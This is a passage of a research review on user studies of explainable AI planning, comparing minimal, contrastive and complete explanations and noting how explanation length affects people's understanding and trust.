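In their earlier account, Chakraborti and colleagues add that the players seemed to fall into two groups, one much more willing to ask questions than the other. A system that explains only when asked would therefore leave some people's mistakes uncorrected, while one that always explains would burden others. The earlier account also reports 382 cases in which the plan needed explaining, which is puzzling because 27 people judging 12 maps each could have produced only 324 verdicts. The figure for plans that players should have expected comes from just 40 cases.

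These results cast doubt on the MCE's assumption that the listener can plan as well as the planner. Someone who cannot tell that a plan is wrong according to their current map may also be unable to tell that it is right according to a corrected one. Two corrections might work better for that person with a sentence comparing the routes, even though the sentence adds nothing to the listener's model. The students who wrote cost comparisons in the first experiment may have had such a listener in mind.

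The robot could also have taken the route that the player expected, to avoid the need for an explanation, but these plans had an average cost of 16, and people sometimes asked about them anyway. With a short explanation, averaging 2.5 corrections, the robot could instead follow its optimal plan, which had an average cost of 5.5, about two thirds less. Compromise plans had an average cost of 8.5 and needed one correction.

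### Choosing between explanations

Sreedharan and colleagues tested a preference for brevity more directly in *Bridging the Gap*, where their system explains an agent's decisions with concepts supplied by the user. Each participant saw two explanations of why an alternative plan was worse and chose the more useful one. The system's explanation named the relevant part of the task, such as a missing precondition. The other explanation was much more concise. If the alternative plan failed, this explanation gave only the failed action and the state in which it failed. If the plan's cost was too high, it gave the cost of each step.

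The researchers reasoned that people who valued conciseness above all would find the information about the task superfluous. Instead, 19 of 20 participants chose the longer explanation when the alternative failed, and 16 of 20 did so when it was too expensive. (The reported p-values, 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ and 0.03, do not match an ordinary two-sided test against an even split, which gives about 0.00004 and 0.01. Both preferences are statistically significant either way.)

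This is consistent with minimality as formally defined. The shorter text said that moving left had failed but not why, so it was not a sufficient explanation. The longer one named a single missing precondition, which is about as little as a sufficient explanation can contain. People therefore rejected an explanation that was too short, but they never saw one that was longer than necessary. On average, they rated the completeness of the explanations they chose at only 3.47 and 3.21 out of 5, so even the preferred explanations seem to have left some people wanting more.

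A larger survey did offer people additional information. In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) describe an agent that has learned by trial and error to cross a grid while avoiding traps and a monster. It explains its behaviour by listing what it expects to happen. To limit the length of this list, it can compare its own strategy with one that the user suggests. If *Q*ₜ(*s*, *a*) is the value that the agent has learned to expect from action *a* in state *s*, the program adds a bonus *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) to the actions the user has asked about:

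*Q*_f(*s*, *a*) = *Q*ₜ(*s*, *a*) + *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*).

The agent then simulates both strategies and reports the consequences of its own that the user's strategy would not have.

The researchers showed 82 people pairs of explanations and asked which helped them better understand the agent's behaviour. Some explanations gave only the differences from the second-best action or strategy, and others gave all the consequences. Participants then said which properties had influenced their choices. They preferred explanations that gave plenty of information and that covered the agent's whole strategy rather than its next action.

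These answers show what people thought had influenced them, which may not be what actually did. The wording may also have encouraged the result, since few people would say they chose an explanation because it contained little information. The survey listed length separately from amount of information, and the researchers do not report a preference for length, so people may have wanted more information but not longer explanations.

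Van der Waa and colleagues point out that the best next action was usually obvious because the example was so simple. Explaining that action would have told people what they already knew, whereas the strategy was new to them. If so, the preference for strategies fits the view that an explanation should fill a gap in the listener's knowledge. People might choose differently in a complicated task where each action is puzzling. The survey measured what people liked and what they thought helped them, but did not test whether they could predict the agent's next move.

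People may also prefer one explanation to another of the same size. *Towards Understanding User Preferences for Explanation Types in Model Reconciliation* (Zahedi, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) compared kinds of correction that the theory treats as equivalent. In a cargo transport task, people preferred explanations related to the effects of actions.

*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* cites this result as a reason to study how a system should choose between several minimal explanations. A designer could apply it by giving corrections about effects a smaller penalty in the search. Some explanations would still tie, such as the two minimally monotonic explanations in the Fetch example, which each contain one precondition and one effect. Zahedi and colleagues studied how much importance people attach to different corrections, but a system that favors effects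 could choose the wrong explanation if the fact the listener most needs is a precondition.

### Understanding a task and understanding a text

*Bridging the Gap* also tested what people could do after receiving an explanation. Participants had three minutes to solve a version of the Sokoban puzzle with the switch and the box, and the fastest could win a bonus. Whenever someone tried an invalid move, the game showed an explanation and restarted. One group received the missing precondition in words, while the other received a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the screen an AI agent would pay attention to. The highlighted area always included the switch.

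Sreedharan and colleagues collected 60 responses and discarded 12 from people who did not report having looked at the explanation. On average, the 23 people who received explanations in words finished in 44 seconds and 36 steps, and the 25 who received pictures took 134 seconds and 53 steps. Both differences were statistically significant. Time and steps are a stronger measure of understanding than a questionnaire, because people had to use what they had learned. But the explanations differed in both form and content, so this experiment, unlike the earlier one with simplified models, provides no evidence about how much detail is best.

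Recent work on language models also bears on whether people want to read everything that went into a decision. Some of these models write out a long chain of reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked people to rate four kinds of text about the same five questions:

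- the raw trace from the model DeepSeek R1;
- a summary of that trace in fewer than 100 words;
- a detailed explanation that another model wrote afterwards;
- a correct trace that a program built by extracting the relevant facts from the passage in question.

Each participant saw only one kind. The methods section lists 25 people per kind, or 100 in total, although the introduction mentions 125. Ratings run from 1 to 5, and lower is better in the last two rows.

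| Rating | Raw trace | Summary | Detailed explanation | Relevant facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| No major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

(The paper calls these figures medians, but values such as 3.46 are more likely to be averages.)

People rated the raw traces worst on every measure of interpretability. They even thought the raw traces had more gaps than the summaries, although the summaries contained less. A reader who gets lost in a long text may be unable to tell whether a step is missing. Yet the raw traces were the best training material for three of the four smaller models the researchers tested. A record that is useful to a machine can therefore be a poor explanation for a person, as the rule traces of early expert systems were.

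The text that gave only the relevant facts, one or two per question, scored highest on these measures of interpretability. This seems to support minimality, but the texts differed in more than length. The relevant-facts version came from a program that guaranteed it was correct, and its layout was probably more regular too. Bhambri and colleagues tested only the difference between these texts and the raw traces for statistical significance. The summaries scored slightly higher than the detailed explanations on most of the interpretability questions, but with 25 people in each group, this may be chance.

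Participants also rated their own understanding, but the researchers did not test it. A person can follow every step of a clear argument and still accept a wrong answer. To learn whether the summaries helped people judge the model, the researchers would have needed to include wrong answers and ask participants to identify them.

### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) did include wrong answers. Its 301 participants read language models' answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions, each with an explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers chose questions on which the models' own confidence varied widely, and the three models answered only 50, 55 and 63 per cent of them correctly.

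The researchers measured two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people and the model distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they tended to overestimate how often the answers were right.

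In a second experiment, 179 of the participants saw explanations in three lengths, each with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate, since the model had chosen its answer before it wrote the explanation. Readers had not known how sure the model was, and both gaps narrowed when the researchers matched the wording to the model's confidence, for instance by opening an explanation with an expression of doubt when the model was unsure.

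The three models are now several generations old, but the effect of length may well persist with newer ones because it concerns how people read. This effect is a reason for caution about studies that measure only liking or trust. People may prefer a fuller explanation of a plan because it tells them something they need, or because a long text makes the system seem competent. Researchers cannot distinguish between these reasons by asking people which explanation they find more helpful.

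Steyvers and colleagues studied answers to factual questions, and the same effect may be weaker for plans, because a listener can check a correction to a map against a route more easily than most people can check an answer about chemistry. Still, researchers could easily use the same design to study plans. The search-and-rescue game contained no impossible plans, and the researchers analysed verdicts by type of explanation only for plans that were optimal for the robot. If some of the robot's plans had been bad, with short and long explanations that made them sound good, the researchers could have learned which length made people more likely to accept a bad plan.

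## Experiments on whether contrastive explanations help

To test whether contrast helps, researchers have to compare people who receive an explanation that refers to an alternative with people who receive one that does not. Only some of the relevant studies did this. Experiments on length do not settle the question, because a contrastive explanation is not always shorter than a complete one.

### Satisfaction with contrasting plans

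Krarup and colleagues tested model restriction on 20 volunteers, including students, engineers, a chemist and a copywriter. In model restriction, the planner makes a new plan that follows the user's suggestion. The volunteers imagined they worked in the warehouse with the robots Tom and Jerry. They asked the tool about the plan until they were satisfied with their understanding or no longer found the tool useful. For ten of them, the tool coloured the differences between the old and new plans and highlighted the costs. The other ten saw the two plans side by side without highlighting.

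The group with highlighting asked more questions (an average of 5.1, against 3.7) and spent slightly longer on the task (24 minutes, against 21). On a five-point satisfaction questionnaire, its median answer was 4 ("somewhat agree"), while the other group's was a neutral 3. The researchers report a p-value of about 0.0000001, which is too small for their t-statistic if the test compared 20 people. It is consistent with a test on about 160 separate answers, so they probably treated every answer as independent. Treating them that way overstates the evidence, because answers from the same person tend to be similar.

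Both groups received a contrasting plan, so the study tested the effect of highlighting, not of contrast. It also measured whether people felt they understood the plan, without checking whether they did. Participants found the comparisons useful, but one wanted to know the rules behind the plan, and another expected an argument for using one thing over anything else.

*Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions* (Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar method to problems in which one program makes a joint decision for several agents. The user asks why the solution lacks some property, and the program solves the problem again with that property required. In a user study covering four kinds of problem, people were more satisfied with the original solution after seeing the explanations. They liked the contrastive explanations at least as much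 as those from existing methods.

One of the existing methods gives counterfactual explanations, which describe changes to the facts that would have given users what they wanted. Suppose a nurse asks why she is rostered to work on Sunday. A contrastive explanation could be that two colleagues would have to work double shifts if she had Sunday off. A counterfactual explanation could be that she would have had Sunday off if she had given it a higher priority. An earlier version of the paper (2023) describes how the researchers recruited 40 computer science students or graduates for this comparison and used two kinds of problem. They left out another kind because nobody could realistically have acted on the counterfactual suggestions.

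The researchers predicted that contrastive explanations would make people more satisfied and less inclined to complain. Both measures are ambiguous. For example, the nurse might drop her complaint because she understands that the roster is fair, or because she found the comparison persuasive even though her objection was justified.

### Predicting an agent's next move

*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) reports the least favourable results for contrastive explanations. The study compared contrastive and complete explanations of a policy, a rule that gives an agent an action for every state it might be in. Participants had to predict an agent's next move at a marked position in a maze.

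The explanations were decision trees, in which the reader answered yes-or-no questions about Bob's position until they reached a result. A complete tree always gave π(*s*), Bob's action in state *s*. The contrastive trees relied on the policy of another agent, Alice, which participants had memorised. They gave "same as Alice" where the two agents' actions matched, and π(*s*) elsewhere. Alice moved up if her vertical position was below 10 and down otherwise, and stayed put if something blocked that move.

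The researchers recruited 87 people through the crowdworking site Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded 36 who failed the practice questions. Each of the remaining 51 made four predictions with each type of tree. Small trees had four or five possible endings and large ones had nine or ten. The table shows which type of tree people used faster and which they found easier, if the difference was statistically significant. It also shows the percentage of correct predictions.

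| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Faster | Rated easier | Correct with complete tree | Correct with contrastive tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | Neither | Complete | 86% | 80% |
| Small | Large | Complete | Complete | 83% | 72% |
| Large | Small | Neither | Neither | 84% | 92% |
| Large | Large | Complete | Neither | 90% | 80% |

Contrastive trees were never significantly better than complete trees on any measure, even when they were about half the size. None of the differences in accuracy was significant. The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed and treated response time as the main measure.

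Narayanan and colleagues tentatively suggest that the contrastive trees were harder to use because people had to keep Alice's policy in mind. Someone who reaches "same as Alice" still has to recall her rule and apply it to the marked position. Memory alone was probably not the problem, because 98 per cent of participants correctly answered a question about Alice's policy halfway through, but applying the rule may still have taken time. In each row of the table, the contrastive tree led to "same as Alice" for one of the two policies and gave the action directly for the other. If the researchers' explanation is right, the contrastive trees should have been slow mainly when they led to "same as Alice".

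The experiment shows that describing something by reference to something else has a drawback, which is missing from the usual argument for contrast. It is weaker evidence about answers to "why this rather than that?", because neither type of tree gave any reason for Bob's moves. Participants also had not expected Bob to follow Alice's policy. They learned it only because the experiment required it, so the contrast did not correct a mistake or resolve anyone's puzzlement.

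Alice's policy was not a very suitable foil for Bob's either. Narayanan and colleagues acknowledge that a contrast makes sense only when the two cases have a lot in common, as Lipton argued. But they generated Bob's policies at random, so any resemblance to Alice's was largely accidental. A contrastive description saves space when an agent behaves as expected nearly everywhere, but not if its tree is as large as the complete one.

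Contrastive explanations can work better when people have to compare two things. Narayanan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Yotam Amitai and Ofra Amir in which participants chose the better of two learned policies more effectively with an explanation that contrasted the policies than with a complete summary of each. Choosing between policies requires knowing where they differ, but predicting Bob's next move also requires knowing what he does where he and Alice agree.

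### Explaining only the important turns of a route

Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, tested what happens when an explanation of a robot's route leaves out the unimportant moves. Their program explains only critical states, where the choice of action makes a large difference. If δ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the probability that action *a* leads from state *s* to *s*′, and ρ(*s*′) is the expected remaining distance from *s*′, the expected distance after choosing *a* is

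ω(*s*, *a*) = the sum of δ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) × ρ(*s*′) over every *s*′.

A state is critical if the highest and lowest values of ω differ by more than a threshold set by the designer. In the paper's example, a robot can go east or south. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the robot stays put. The expected remaining distance is 5.555 from the square to the east, 9.999 from the square to the south, and 6.666 from the robot's current square. Going east therefore gives 0.9 × 5.555 + 0.1 × 6.666, or about 5.7, and going south gives about 9.7. The difference of 4 is above the threshold of zero, so the explanation includes this move.

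One hundred people on Mechanical Turk saw three maps, each with a route and seven versions of an explanation. One version gave no explanation. Three concerned a single move: one only stated the move, another added that it led to the shortest route, and the third added that it left the most flexible route ahead. The other three concerned the whole journey. The plain version listed every move, the selective version listed only the critical ones, and the full contrastive version listed the critical ones with reasons.

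When an explanation concerned a single move, people thought they understood the move better if they were given reasons, and they preferred the versions with reasons to the plain one. A version that included only the critical moves took people less time than a plain list of all the moves, but they rated their understanding of it lower and trusted it less. The full list was preferred by 58 per cent of people and the selective version by 26 per cent.

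The full contrastive version combined the reasons with the selection. It took much less time than the plain list but did not increase understanding, although the researchers had predicted it would. In their summary, they nevertheless state that contrastive explanations increase understanding overall. On average, people trusted the full version more than the plain list. When they chose among this version and three that each used only one of its features, 29 per cent preferred it, barely more than the 25 per cent expected by chance.

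Leaving out moves unsurprisingly lowered the ratings, because nobody had asked about any particular move. A person looking at a route may just want to know where the robot goes, and the selective version in the paper's example left out three of the seven moves. The contrast was also only implicit, since "It leads to the shortest route" compares a move with every alternative without specifying one or how much longer it would be. A person who had expected the robot to go south might have learned more from hearing that this would add four squares to the route.

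People rated their own understanding in this study too, so the results do not show which version would have helped them most if the robot had gone wrong or they had needed to plan a route themselves. The time saving is more objective. The researchers suggest it may matter more on large maps, but they tested only ten-by-ten grids.

### The difficulty of asking the right question

A system that explains a plan by comparing it with the user's own alternative needs the user to propose one, which can be difficult. In a pilot study by Fouilhé and colleagues, members of the public often struggled to formulate questions about a plan. They used the explanations less than the researchers had intended and asked only a narrow range of questions, so the researchers added a program that suggests up to three questions at each stage.

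In the main study, 131 people planned a family's afternoon from 19 activities that could not all fit. Each activity was worth points, and participants had 15 minutes to find the combination with the most points, with a bonus for coming close to the maximum of 27. They could ask about conflicts, such as why the plan left out an activity or what they would have to give up to include it. One group of 65 chose from fixed questions and received answers in fixed wording. The other 66 could type their own questions or click on suggestions, and language models interpreted the questions and worded the answers. The same conventional planning software found the conflicts for both groups.

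| Result | Fixed wording | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Average best score (out of 27) | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| People who reached 27 | 9 of 65 | 10 of 66 |
| Average time in minutes | 14.0 | 13.9 |
| Average number of questions | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The scores did not differ significantly, but people in the language-model group rated the explanations significantly better for improving their plans and for making the task less difficult. They asked half as many questions, but one question could cover several activities, and their questions led to an average of about 42 queries to the planning software. Many clicked on a suggested question about whether they could add any other activity without losing those they had. Asking this is an efficient way to improve a plan, but it is not a "why" question and involves no particular foil.

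In the language-model group, people who asked more questions tended to get higher scores (a correlation of 0.33). The other group showed no significant relationship. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that engaging with the conversational version helps people score higher. Alternatively, people who were good at the task may have known what to ask, and the conversational version may have given them more freedom to ask it.

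Both groups received information about the same kinds of conflict, so the study compared two ways of presenting explanations, not contrastive explanations with other kinds. It had no group without explanations because an earlier study had found that explaining goal conflicts was better than explaining nothing. The newer study used only one task and a small language model, GPT-4.1-mini, which interpreted 91 of 100 checked questions correctly. A more capable model might do better.

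Almost 62 per cent of the questions in the language-model group came from the program's suggestions, so people did use the explanations, but the program had chosen most of the questions. The researchers had also switched off the feature that let users add new goals, so that everyone had the same task. In ordinary use, a plan might puzzle someone because it ignores a goal that the designers never listed. Suggestions based on the existing goals cannot reveal this, and may lead the user to a question that is easy to answer but is not the one they had.

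### Predicting the listener's alternative

A system can predict a foil instead of asking for one. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested this with advice about exercise. They also measured how well people performed after the help had stopped, which the other studies did not.

Participants had to choose the best of seven exercises for a series of fictional people. One of them, Natalie, is 62 and not very active, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes indoor group activities. The computer recommends pilates. Its one-sided explanation covers the intensity of the exercise, her goals and her preferences. The contrastive explanation states that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for her flexibility.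 It leaves out anything on which the two exercises are equal.

The researchers trained a model on the choices of members of the public, without any help, to predict this popular mistake. They used separate weights, learned from an expert's choices, to find the differences. If *w*ᵢ is the expert's weight for consideration *i*, and *g*ᵢ measures how well an exercise suits the person in that respect, the program calculates

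Δᵢ = *w*ᵢ*g*ᵢ(recommendation) − *w*ᵢ*g*ᵢ(foil).

A positive Δᵢ favours the recommendation, and a negative one favours the foil. The explanation omits considerations whose Δᵢ is zero. A language model then turns the result into prose and adds background facts, such as that pilates stretches the muscles.

The study recruited 800 people online and kept 628 after removing those who had rushed, paused for too long or shown signs of not following the task. Everyone answered five questions without help, then 14 with the kind of help assigned to their group, then five more without help. About 71 per cent of the computer's recommendations were right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the last five questions, adjusted for performance in the first five, and how often people followed the computer when it was wrong.

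| Help during the 14 questions | Correct afterwards | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own choice | 43% | 59% |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 47% | 58% |

People who saw a contrast with the predicted choice learned significantly more than those who received one-sided explanations (p = 0.02). The two groups were about equally accurate while they had the computer's help, so the extra learning did not come with worse decisions. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that contrast can help people, because the researchers compared it directly with an explanation that had no foil and tested what people could do. The effect was modest, at 8 percentage points, or less than half a question out of five. The final test came straight after the help,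 so the study did not measure how long the improvement lasts.

#### Why the listener's own choice did not work better

The group that entered a choice before seeing the advice did not learn significantly more than the one-sided group, although people's own choices should make the best foils if contrastive explanations work by addressing the alternative the listener has in mind. The group also did not differ significantly from the predicted-choice group, so its result does not rule out some benefit.

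One reason may be that people who entered a choice first saw fewer contrasts. When their choice matched the computer's recommendation, the program had nothing to contrast it with and gave a one-sided explanation. In the predicted-choice group, someone who already had the right answer could still learn why a popular alternative was wrong. People may also dislike having their answers criticised. Those who entered a choice first felt less competent, less free to decide and less connected to the computer than those who saw a contrast straight away.

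Predicting the foil avoids this criticism only if the prediction is good enough. Buçinca and colleagues used one model for everybody, although the choices it was trained on varied greatly from person to person. Participants learned more with the predicted foil than with a random exercise as the foil, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). They point out that even a random exercise usually suited the fictional person in some way, which would have made it a fairly sensible foil. A random medical treatment would probably be a much worse foil.

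The benefits also varied between people. Those who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking got 52 per cent right after seeing contrasts with the predicted choice, compared with 42 per cent for those who scored low. Contrasts may be more useful to people who are willing to reconsider their own answers.

#### Contrasts that defend a wrong answer

Contrastive explanations did not protect people from bad advice. When the computer was wrong, it recommended the most common wrong answer and contrasted it with the next most common one. The explanation could therefore give good reasons for choosing the better of two wrong answers without mentioning the right one. Across all the groups with help, people got 14 per cent of these questions right, compared with 29 per cent for those without help.

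A planner's explanation can mislead in the same way if it compares the plan only with a weak alternative. Asking "why not this other plan?" gives users some control over the comparison, but they can't ask about a better plan if they don't know of one. Buçinca and colleagues therefore think such explanations are best kept for when the computer is confident in its advice. This still depends on that confidence being justified.

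### Why the studies disagree

Whether the foil is a mistake people are likely to repeat may matter more than whether it comes from the particular listener. Someone who learns why resistance training is wrong for Natalie can use the same reason for the next person who wants to be more flexible. Alice's policy, which meant nothing to people before the experiment, did not help them as a foil. The exercise that most people would have chosen did help, so a foil does not have to come from the particular listener. Using the listener's own choice does not guarantee success either, since the group that entered their own choices did not clearly do better than the one-sided group.

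This would also explain an apparent exception to the idea that contrast helps only with the question at hand. Buçinca and colleagues found that contrast improved people's scores on new cases they handled without help, which requires some general understanding of the task. Narayanan and colleagues also tested something general, Bob's behaviour anywhere in the maze, but their contrastive explanations did not correct any habit of thought. A complete description of Bob's policy contained the answer to every test question, so a contrastive one could do better only if it was quicker to read.

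The size of the complete explanation is another possible reason. Narayanan and colleagues expect contrast to become more useful when the complete explanation is too large to follow easily, but they kept their trees small enough to fit on a screen. Chen and colleagues' example route had seven moves, and the one-sided explanation for Natalie had three short parts. People could read all of these, so none of the experiments tested contrast on a planning model with thousands of statements, where the argument for leaving details out is strongest.

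Some evaluations measure the text of explanations rather than people's understanding. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of generating contrastive robot explanations by their length, a readability score and how well they kept the meaning of the original text.

A more decisive experiment would let people ask about a large plan in their own words and randomly give them either a contrastive answer or a complete one. It would then test them on the choice they had asked about and on a new task, and score the two tests separately, because contrastive answers might well do better on the first and complete answers on the second.
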